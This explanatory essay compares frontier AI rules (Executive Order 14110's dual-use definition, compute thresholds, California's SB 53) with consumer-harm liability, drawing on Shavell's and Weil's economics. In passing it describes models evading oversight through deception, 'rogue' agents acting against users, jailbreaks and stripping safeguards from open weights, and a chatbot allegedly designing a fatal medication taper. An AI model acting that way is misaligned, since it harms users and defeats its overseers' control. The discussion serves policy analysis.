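# Why dual-use foundation models are regulated by size and weapons risk, and how consumer-harm rules differ

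## Two ways to regulate an AI model

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) models in two broad ways. Some laws impose duties on a company because its model is very large or very capable, whether or not the model has hurt anyone. Under Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a California statute of September 2025, a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations must publish a report on the model no later than its release. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Other laws let an injured person or the state sue the company after harm occurs. In 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, after she died. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the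 anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

The California duty applies to the company even if its model never harms a user. For their claim, the parents have to connect what ChatGPT wrote with their daughter's death, whatever the size of the model it runs on.

*Frontier rules* are laws and government policies that set requirements for a model or its developer based on the model's size or capability, before any harm occurs. *Consumer-harm rules* are consumer-protection, product-liability and similar laws, which officials and private plaintiffs enforce mainly after a company has deceived or injured someone. Lawyers call action before harm *ex ante* and action after it *ex post*.

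Frontier rules exist mainly because people fear that a model might give an untrained person the help needed to make a nerve agent or a dangerous pathogen. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, included that risk in the US federal government's definition of a dual-use foundation model. His successor revoked the order less than fifteen months later, but its terms and its best-known number are still in use.

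### What the terms mean

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can draft letters, write software and answer medical questions. A model contains a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it produces from a given input. Training sets their values. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes training as using numerous examples, which for a language model can mean trillions of small units of text.

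Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The similar abbreviation FLOPS often stands for floating-point operations per second, which measures speed rather than a total.

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) total operations for training a model and a threshold of 10^20 operations *per second* for a cluster of computers. A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model to the 10^26 threshold. Real clusters run below their maximum and would take longer.

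A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A capability threshold is a described ability, such as giving novices real help with a weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards when a model reaches it. "Frontier model" loosely means a foundation model among the most capable of its time. California law instead uses a fixed compute threshold, defining a frontier model as any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

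CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons use disease-causing organisms or the toxins they make. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without the nuclear explosion that a nuclear weapon produces. The order's section on CBRN threats put "a particular focus on biological weapons". It also told the White House science office to draw up a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and similar material. The screening concerns suppliers of physical ingredients and would work the same way whichever AI model a buyer had consulted.

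Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model's help than with other available tools. Suppose 20 of 100 novices could complete a laboratory procedure with textbooks and a search engine, and 30 could if they also had a model. The uplift would be ten percentage points. NTIA made the same kind of comparison when it considered whether developers should release their models' weights openly. It counted only the "marginal risk", which is the risk that open release adds to the risk from existing technologies, including closed models.

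California's statute makes a similar exclusion. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as one involving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition excludes risk from information that anyone can find in much the same form outside a foundation model. A model that only repeats a public textbook therefore poses no catastrophic risk under this definition. The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, systemic risk, for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, including harm to society and to rights.

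### The definition in Executive Order 14110

"Dual-use" is an old export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. Section 3(k) of the order (Federal Register, 2023) joined it to "foundation model" and precisely defined the combined term.

The definition first requires that a model be "trained on broad data". Such a model "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that it learns by predicting missing or upcoming pieces of its data, without people labelling each example. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, which NTIA read as excluding models with fewer than 10 billion. It must also be applicable across a wide range of contexts, so a program that only reads X-rays doesn't qualify. Many commercial models meet these conditions, none of which involves a dangerous capability.

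The next condition narrows the class to models that perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. A chatbot that gives one patient bad advice may endanger that patient, but this falls far short of a serious risk to national public health. A model also meets the condition if a developer or user could easily modify it to reach that level of performance. Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small amount of new data, costs far less than training a model from scratch, so a model that lacks an ability at release may gain it later at little cost.

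Three dangers follow as examples. The words "such as by" introduce them, so the list is open.

Under the first criterion, a model qualifies if it makes it substantially easier for people without expertise to design, make, obtain or use a CBRN weapon. This is a legal test of uplift, since it compares what a non-expert can do with the model against the barrier that person faced before. A model that only saves time for a trained weapons scientist fits the test poorly. Because the clause lists acquisition separately from design, a model could qualify by helping a non-expert obtain an agent, even if it were no help in designing one.

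The cyberattack clause covers models that enable "powerful offensive cyber operations" by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of potential targets. A model that could only help an attacker break into one badly protected website would not qualify.

The remaining danger is that a model could evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation, possibly with no malicious user involved. In 2024 NTIA's *Glossary* called this an "as-yet speculative" risk and said that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, lacked the abilities needed for it. That judgement soon became outdated. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that by October 2026 state attorneys general were suing OpenAI partly over "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against the user's intention, and that Iowa had a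 separate count about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

Under the last sentence of the definition, a model qualifies even if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting the unsafe abilities. A company could train its model to refuse every question about pathogens, and it would still be a dual-use foundation model as long as it still had the underlying ability. It also doesn't matter whether anyone has ever misused the model, because the definition depends on what the model can do.

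It makes practical sense for the definition to include models with safeguards, because a determined user can get around or remove them. Users of closed models get around refusals with cleverly worded requests, which is called jailbreaking. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with modest resources can train the safeguards away and share the altered copy, and NTIA points out that the developer cannot then recall the weights.

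### Reports for large models, existing law for consumers

Biden's order covered both weapons and consumer harm, but in different sections and with different tools. Its statement of principles, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), shows this split. The principle on safety and security calls for testing AI systems and mitigating their risks "before they are put to use". Under a separate principle on consumers, the federal government is to "enforce existing consumer protection laws" and introduce appropriate new safeguards against fraud, bias and other harms.

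Section 4 carried out the safety principle. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute on the supply of goods and services that national defence needs, and told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. According to the Federal Register text, a company had to tell the government:

- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work against sophisticated threats;
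- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued testing guidance, the company's report had to include any tests it had run on software exploits, on self-replication, and on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. Companies therefore had to report their safeguards, but having safeguards did not exclude a model from the definition. Section 4.2 required companies to inform the government but did not give the Commerce Department power to forbid a release.

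The reporting duty began when a company planned to train a model, before anyone could test the model's abilities, so it needed a trigger that the company could calculate in advance. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting. Until then, the threshold was more than 10^26 operations for any model, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second had to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power.

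The definition and the interim triggers are easy to confuse, but they did not match. A model trained with 10^25 operations could meet the full definition and still fall outside the interim reporting requirement. Developers had to report a model above 10^26 even if it contained no useful information about weapons. The biological trigger fits the definition worst. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences hardly counts as "trained on broad data", and it may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters, yet the order set a threshold for such models a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently cared more about the biological danger than about a consistent definition. How well any count of operations tracks dangerous ability is disputed.

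Section 8 of the order, "Protecting Consumers, Patients, Passengers, and Students", contained no compute threshold and no reporting duty for developers. It encouraged independent regulatory agencies, "as they deem appropriate", to consider using their full range of powers against fraud, discrimination and threats to privacy, and to clarify where existing rules already applied to AI. Section 5.3 used similar language for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency. Independent agencies are partly insulated from the President's control, and the order's definition of "agency" excluded them, so the mild wording does not prove that consumers mattered less to the White House.

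Section 8 gave ordinary departments firm instructions. The Department of Health and Human Services had to form an AI task force and set up a programme for tracking clinical errors caused by AI. It also had to consider what pre-market assessment of AI health tools would require, so the section covered prevention as well as responses to harm. Unlike those in Section 4, its measures depend on where people use AI, such as in a clinic or a school, regardless of the model's size.

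The existing laws that Section 8 relied on are mostly general. Federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices let agencies and attorneys general sue companies that mislead or injure consumers. Eight attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and according to Bernard and Hendrix, their main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Product-liability and negligence law lets injured people and their families bring their own claims. Matthew and Maria Raine filed the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco as successors to Adam Raine. It pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability (which requires no proof of carelessness) and negligence. It also includes a claim under California's unfair competition law and two claims that arise from Adam's death.

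Such suits can also affect future models. Texas, which sued OpenAI later in October 2026 under the state's deceptive trade practices law, wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and a court-appointed expert to approve the company's new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The expert would approve models in advance, even though the state's claim is about past deception.

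### Revocation and survival

President Donald Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with 77 other actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, required senior officials to review all agency policies, regulations and other actions taken under Order 14110.

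The consumer-protection statutes remained in force because they did not depend on the order, but the reporting duty for large models did. The duty's definition survives word for word in the online glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, under *dual-use foundation model*, but only as a reference text. The 10^26 figure has more legal force because California wrote it into SB 53. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so a company that complies with it can still face a consumer-protection suit. The statute does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it.

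The table sets the two approaches next to each other, with Order 14110 and SB 53 as the examples of frontier rules.

| | Frontier rules | Consumer-harm rules |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers them | A model's training compute or ability; for some duties, also the developer's revenue | A misleading claim, an unfair practice, a defective product or an injury, whatever the model's size |
| When they act | During training, at or before release, and at intervals afterwards | Mainly after the claim has reached the public or the injury has happened |
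| Who enforces them | A designated public authority: the Commerce Department under Order 14110, the state attorney general alone under SB 53 | State attorneys general, federal agencies such as the FTC, and injured people or their families |
| What the enforcer must show | That the developer failed to publish or report what the rule requires, made a false statement about the risk, or broke its own published safety framework; no injury is necessary | That the company misled consumers or treated them unfairly; in an injury suit, that a defect or carelessness caused the harm |

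## What the theory of regulation says about acting before harm

Economists were weighing lawsuits after an accident against safety rules before it long before anyone trained a large AI model. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that decide which works better:

- whether the public authority or the private parties know more about the risk;
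- whether the injurer could pay for all the harm it might do;
- whether anyone would sue it;
- what each system costs to run.

He concluded that liability should mainly govern the typical accident, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules as well.

A more technical version of the argument turns the middle two tests into a formula. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, imagines a firm that spends an amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as the firm spends more, and an accident does harm *h*. Society does best when the firm minimises the total of

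*x* + *p(x)* × *h*.

A firm that fears only lawsuits minimises something else:

*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue, *y* is the firm's assets, and min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of harm and assets. If victims always sue and the firm can always pay, the two formulas match and lawsuits produce the right amount of care. Otherwise the firm spends too little on care. Regulation also falls short in the model, because the regulator can't see how much harm each firm might do and so sets one standard to suit the average. Firms less dangerous than average then spend too much on care, and more dangerous ones spend too little.

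### The four tests applied

Regulators' knowledge is the weakest ground for regulating AI models in advance. Shavell's example of a risk best left to liability is a man cutting down a tree in his backyard, because he knows more about the tree and the neighbour's garage than any authority could. AI developers likewise know more about their models than outsiders do. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a law professor who wants liability at the centre of AI policy, argues that most of the expertise is in the laboratories and that governments will struggle to match it.

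Weapons are a partial exception because governments hold secret information about weapon designs and the groups that want them, which they can't simply give to a company. Shavell extends his model to a case where only the regulator knows part of the risk, and finds that regulation works better than liability when the danger is much greater than firms suppose. For an ordinary consumer injury, the developer usually knows more than any agency about how its product behaves.

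Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. A large AI company can pay for most consumer injuries but could not pay for a pandemic. Weil believes insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, that covers about 1,000 deaths, while a million deaths would come to $10 trillion.

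This argument does not cover every incident that California calls catastrophic. SB 53's definition starts at just over 50 deaths, or about $500 million at the same value per life, which a large developer could pay. Acting early to prevent incidents of that size needs a different justification.

One possible reason to regulate before harm occurs is that victims may be unable to sue successfully. Shavell lists harms that are hard to trace, that appear only years later, or that are spread so thinly that no victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. After a weapons attack, victims suing a developer would have to show that its model's help made a difference, and the criminal's role would make it harder to hold the developer liable. Current law offers them little help. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects that a developer that had done the standard testing would escape liability if someone bypassed its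 safeguards to run a massive scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Victims of a weapons attack would probably face the same obstacle. Consumer injuries are easier to trace, particularly when the user has kept the conversation, but many are too small to be worth a lawyer's time.

For both kinds of harm, liability costs less to run than safety rules. Courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas companies must comply with a safety rule every year, including years in which no disaster would have happened anyway. Inspecting every consumer app in advance would be very expensive. A rule for weapons risk can cost much less if it covers only a few developers, which is one reason to use training compute to decide who is covered.

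### Two worked examples

Suppose a developer could spend $200 million a year on precautions that would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.1% to 0.01%. That reduction of 0.09 percentage points would avoid $900 million a year in expected harm (0.09% of $1 trillion). After subtracting the cost of the precautions, society would gain $700 million a year.

The developer has $50 billion in assets and can lose no more than that, so the same reduction saves its owners an expected 0.09% of $50 billion, or $45 million. The precaution would cost them $200 million, so liability alone does not induce them to take it. This assumes that victims would certainly sue and win. If they had an even chance of doing so, the saving would fall to $22.5 million.

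Replacing strict liability with negligence would barely strengthen the firm's incentive to take the precaution. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces the firm's expected liability by $45 million. Under negligence, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, so the precaution would remove its entire expected liability of $50 million (0.1% of $50 billion). Shavell shows in general that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, but here the difference is only $5 million.

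In this example, strict liability would make the precaution worthwhile only if the firm had at least about $222 billion to lose. A few technology companies are worth more than that, so the threat of ruin might be enough to make them take the precaution. The argument from inability to pay therefore applies most strongly to smaller developers and to even larger disasters.

In the consumer example, a defect costs 100,000 users $50 each, or $5 million in total, and a fix costs $1 million. The firm should fix the defect, and it can easily pay the full $5 million if it doesn't. But hardly anyone sues over $50. If only 10% of users recover their loss, the firm pays $500,000 and saves $500,000 by leaving the defect in place. It would fix the defect only if it expected more than 20% of users to recover.

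Advance approval would be a clumsy remedy, because the firm can pay and the harm is easy to measure. The problem is that nobody has a reason to bring the claim. A class action, which covers all the users in one suit, can raise the firm's liability towards $5 million. A public agency can sue without having lost anything itself. Civil penalties also help, because a penalty of thousands of dollars per violation makes up for the many violations that nobody pursues. The enforcement record shows how well agencies do this in practice.

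A government can use both lawsuits and required care, and in most of the cases Shavell models, a combination works best. In his numerical example, each firm might do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. When firms have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the best policy combines lawsuits with a required $70 of care, and most firms spend more than $70 because they fear being sued. When assets are $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the best required level rises to $86.12 and lawsuits add nothing. A $50 billion firm could pay only a twentieth of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster, a much smaller share than firms in the second case could pay.

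Regulation in Shavell's model requires a firm to take precautions, whereas Executive Order 14110 required only reports. The $900 million calculation therefore supports mandatory precautions, and supports disclosure only to the extent that it leads companies to take them.

Economists also disagree about whether a firm that follows the rules should still face lawsuits. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when innovation is worth more to society than to the firm, a firm that complies with a safety standard should sometimes face no liability, because the fear of litigation discourages useful work. Weil wants any new AI statute to say explicitly that it leaves liability in place.

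### Rare disasters and irreversible releases

Lawsuits work partly because experience accumulates. Courts work out what reasonable care means from many similar accidents, and insurers set premiums from past claims. In the consumer example, a firm with 100,000 affected users would soon see from their complaints whether a fix had worked.

Nobody can rely on experience to learn how to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster. If the yearly chance of one is 0.1%, a country has about a 90% chance of getting through a century without one. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, that figure is 99%. A hundred years without a disaster would therefore be very little evidence that the precautions were working, and learning from a disaster would mean suffering the damage first.

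Regulators can instead act on predictions of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested after vetoing an earlier AI bill, argues that evidence for policy includes modelling, adversarial testing and comparison with past cases as well as observed harm. It notes that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage. AI forecasts are less certain than this comparison suggests, because physicists understand bombs very well, whereas how much a chatbot helps a would-be poisoner is an open empirical question. The report also quotes an international panel of scientists, who warn that early measures may turn out to be unnecessary but that waiting for better evidence "could leave society unprepared".

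Waiting for harm before acting is riskier when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it overnight or switch it off. Once weights are published, a court could still award damages, but no order to the developer would remove the model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. The developer can therefore prevent misuse by everyone only before release.

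This is a strong reason to test open-weight models before release, but a weaker one for closed models, because the developer can withdraw them. It applies to a closed model mainly if someone steals the weights, which may be why the 2023 order required companies to report how they protected model weights.

### Can liability reach a catastrophe?

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that some firms can't pay for the harm they cause, and proposes to solve this problem within liability law. He would have courts or legislatures impose strict liability on developers of frontier systems, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers. He would also add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, whenever a system caused a small harm that could easily have been enormous.

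His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each plaintiff receives an extra $20 million. The company pays for the risk in each case like this one, before a catastrophe can bankrupt it or close the courts.

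The proposal has advantages over a rulebook. Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe, so a regulator can only require today's best practice, and a company that complies has no reason to look for anything better. A company that expects to pay for every risk has a reason to look for better methods, and might even delay a release until they improve. Weil also responds to the objection that juries can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe. He points out that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and have to make it earlier, before a failure of the system has provided evidence.

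Current law makes such punitive damages hard to award, because they normally require malice or recklessness and courts dislike awards that are many times the actual loss. In the clinical trial, the ratio would be 200 to 1. A legislature could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but the courts' concern about high ratios is partly constitutional.

A deeper problem is that there may not be enough near misses. Weil calculates that if there are 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms 1,000 times larger than the insurable maximum, but that with only ten they probably can't cover the most extreme risks. In the trillion-dollar example, punitive damages would match the harm only if there were at least 20 near misses per disaster, each costing a $50 billion firm everything it owned. If the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1%, that means one near miss every 50 years,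 and few executives would change their plans for something they expect to happen after they retire.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that liability could push companies to eliminate near misses without doing much about catastrophic risk. He would therefore give most weight to small harms whose prevention would also make catastrophic ones less likely.

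The scheme suits weapons less well than it suits his clinical trial example. In that example the AI system itself misbehaves, and a system that deceives people will probably do so more than once, leaving victims who can sue. If the police arrest someone who has used a chatbot to plan a nerve-agent attack, the plot may be the clearest possible warning, but nobody has been injured, so nobody can claim damages. An attack that fails after hurting a few people would produce plaintiffs, but such cases may be too rare to provide the steady stream of judgments that the arithmetic depends on.

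Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that grows with the dangerous abilities of their models. A company could deploy a model only if it found an insurer or showed that it had enough capital of its own. There is good reason to make this compulsory, because people who couldn't pay a full judgment may sensibly choose not to insure. Shavell notes that a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 judgment spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay.

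Compulsory insurance improves safety only if the insurer can check what the company is doing. Shavell finds that when an insurer can't observe a firm's care, insurance weakens the firm's motive to be careful. AI insurers would need the same reliable tests of dangerous abilities that a regulator would need. The size of the insurance market also matters, because an insurer with $10 billion at risk would value the precautions in the trillion-dollar example at only $9 million a year.

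Weil admits that the insurance requirement is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and advance regulation. In effect, it is a licence that an insurer issues. His scheme would work best for harms of up to tens of billions of dollars, and for systems whose small failures reveal the risk of larger ones. For a rare weapons attack, most of the protection would come from the insurance requirement, which applies before deployment.

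### Policing uses instead of models

Other writers accept that AI can do harm but argue that the law should punish the harmful act and leave the technology alone. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy (2025) make this case for the US states in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. They want states to go after fraud, discrimination and deceptive business practices within their borders, and to leave rules for the national AI market to Congress. Perault and Ramaswamy write on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit from lighter rules.

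Part of their argument is that, under the Constitution, courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. This affects whether the states or the federal government should regulate models, but it doesn't prevent Congress from regulating them before harm occurs.

They also argue that laws against fraud stay useful when the technology changes, whereas technical rules become outdated. A child-safety law from 1998, for example, still lists the fax machine as a way for parents to give consent. They say safety paperwork costs a start-up proportionally more than a large company, and cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12% and large companies' by less than 5%. They add that a developer that must write assessments of catastrophic harm may neglect routine safety problems that affect many more people.

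This argument is persuasive for most consumer harm. The same model can write a birthday poem or a fraudulent invoice, and only the invoice calls for a legal response. Fraudsters usually want money, so the prospect of losing it can deter them. Shavell's tests support the same conclusion, provided that somebody brings the cases.

The argument for relying on punishment after harm fails for mass-casualty weapons. Murder with a nerve agent is already a crime everywhere, but the people most likely to attempt it are the least deterred by punishment, and arresting them afterwards cannot undo the deaths. The argument that regulating beforehand is too costly is also much weaker when a law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because few start-ups could afford to train one.

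Perault and Ramaswamy also claim that New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then awaiting the governor's decision, did not include "a single provision" that strengthened protection against unsafe or harmful use. Yet they also report that the bill required developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm. Their claim that procedures alone do not guarantee safety is more defensible. They also argue that no open-source provider can control what others do with its model, but this weakens their case because it makes precautions before release more important.

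### What a model adds to existing tools

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers have raised a different objection, mainly in the debate over open-weight models. They argue that a danger counts against a model only if the model adds to it, since criminals can already use search engines and textbooks and learn from one another. This idea, called *marginal risk*, has since appeared in official advice. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on whether foundation models create risks beyond those that society already accepts from earlier technologies.

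The objection challenges an assumption in the trillion-dollar example, where the $900 million gain depended on precautions cutting the yearly chance of disaster by 0.09 percentage points. If most attackers whom the model refused would find the same help elsewhere, the reduction might be only 0.01 points. The precautions would then be worth $100 million, less than their $200 million cost. They break even at 0.02 points. A frightening answer from a chatbot isn't enough to justify frontier rules if a library holds the same answer, so supporters have to show that models give attackers substantial help they couldn't get elsewhere.

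The argument is much weaker as a reason to wait for an actual attack. Researchers can measure uplift in experiments with novices, and they have begun to do so. Uplift can also change with each generation of models, so a reassuring result for last year's model is little evidence that this year's is safe.

How much risk a new model appears to add depends on what counts as an existing tool. If each of five successive models adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, no single release looks important compared with the one before it, yet together they add $500 million a year in expected harm. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its exclusion doesn't count other foundation models as existing sources. NTIA's baseline included closed models, so it could miss much of a danger that had built up over several releases.

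## What the frontier laws cover and why their authors say so

Economic theory most strongly supports rules that make a developer take precautions against rare disasters. California, New York and Illinois have enacted milder laws, which require the largest developers to write their own safety rules, publish them, follow them and report certain incidents to the state. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The European Union's law covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American laws.

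### Who must comply with SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) or other material modification. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the resulting model is a frontier model, though neither stage alone would reach the threshold.

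A start-up that fine-tunes another company's large open model is probably exempt, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use, and fine-tuning usually takes little. Since intended use counts, a company that plans a very large training run is covered from the day the run begins.

SB 53 applies to all frontier developers. When they release a model, they must publish a basic report that gives its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities. "Large" frontier developers, whose revenue (with that of their affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must do much more. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*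 (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier laws, wrongly treats SB 53 as covering only these large developers.

SB 53 does little to enforce the lighter duties, however, because its civil penalty applies only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that hid a safety incident would break the law without risking that penalty.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

An incident that passes SB 53's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage counts as catastrophic only if a frontier model does one of three things:

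- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons clause is clearly written for a person who misuses a model while staying in charge of it. It would apply to someone who closely directed a model's help with a nerve agent. The cyberattack clause would not apply if a gang closely directed a model's attack on a hospital network, however great the damage, because humans were supervising the model.

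SB 53's weapons clause also differs from the test in Executive Order 14110. A model met the order's test if it substantially lowered the barrier for non-experts, while SB 53's clause applies only if the help is "expert-level". A model that gave a complete novice the help of a good undergraduate might meet the order's test but not SB 53's.

The definition excludes almost all ordinary consumer harm. If a chatbot gave 60 users dangerous medical advice in separate conversations and they all died, the toll would exceed 50, but the deaths would be separate incidents, and bad medical advice isn't one of the three listed kinds of conduct. The $5 million product defect in the earlier example is only 0.5% of the $1 billion property threshold. Fraud is the main exception because the statute counts "theft by false pretense", so a model that ran a billion-dollar scam without human supervision would qualify.

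SB 53's exclusion for publicly accessible material covers only *information*. If a model examined a user's failed experiment and explained what had gone wrong, a court might well refuse to apply the exclusion, because no textbook offers that help in similar form. The other exclusions are for lawful federal activity and for harm from a combination of programs, if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

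### What SB 53 makes developers do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of models it uses only internally. When the company releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

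The developer chooses what its framework requires. According to an analysis written for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A developer could set a very high bar for calling a model dangerous and still comply. It could also weaken its framework later, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

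Once the company has published a framework, though, SB 53 makes the voluntary promises in it legally binding, much as deceptive-practices law already holds a company to its advertising. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including any failure to follow the framework. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

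A $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. In the trillion-dollar example, the precautions cost $200 million a year, so a developer that had promised them would save money by skipping them unless it expected about 200 maximum penalties a year. Publicity may deter companies more than the fines do. A company that broke its own published safety rules might lose customers, and anyone who later sued it for negligence could use the breach as evidence.

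Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is surprisingly narrow for a law meant to act before harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a hostile government stole the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause until somebody was hurt.

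Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53's whistleblower provisions partly make up for the narrow reporting duty. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and they apply to dangers from any of the developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. An employee who thought stolen weights had created a specific and substantial danger to the public could tell the attorney general without waiting for an injury. If the company retaliated, the employee could sue and recover legal fees.

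### Why California aimed at the frontier

The legislature gave its reasons in findings at the start of SB 53. It was concerned that advanced systems might pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. The law therefore mostly requires every large developer to do what the more careful ones were already doing.

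The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk, and additional legislation may be needed". It left out models below 10^26 operations because it judged that the danger was greatest at the frontier for now, and that covering everyone else would be too burdensome.

Cost is a reasonable ground for exempting small models, but a weaker one for the revenue test. The economic argument for regulation is strongest for developers with few assets, yet SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on those with the most revenue. A start-up that trained an enormous model but had no revenue would have only the lighter duties, even though its model could be as dangerous as a rich competitor's.

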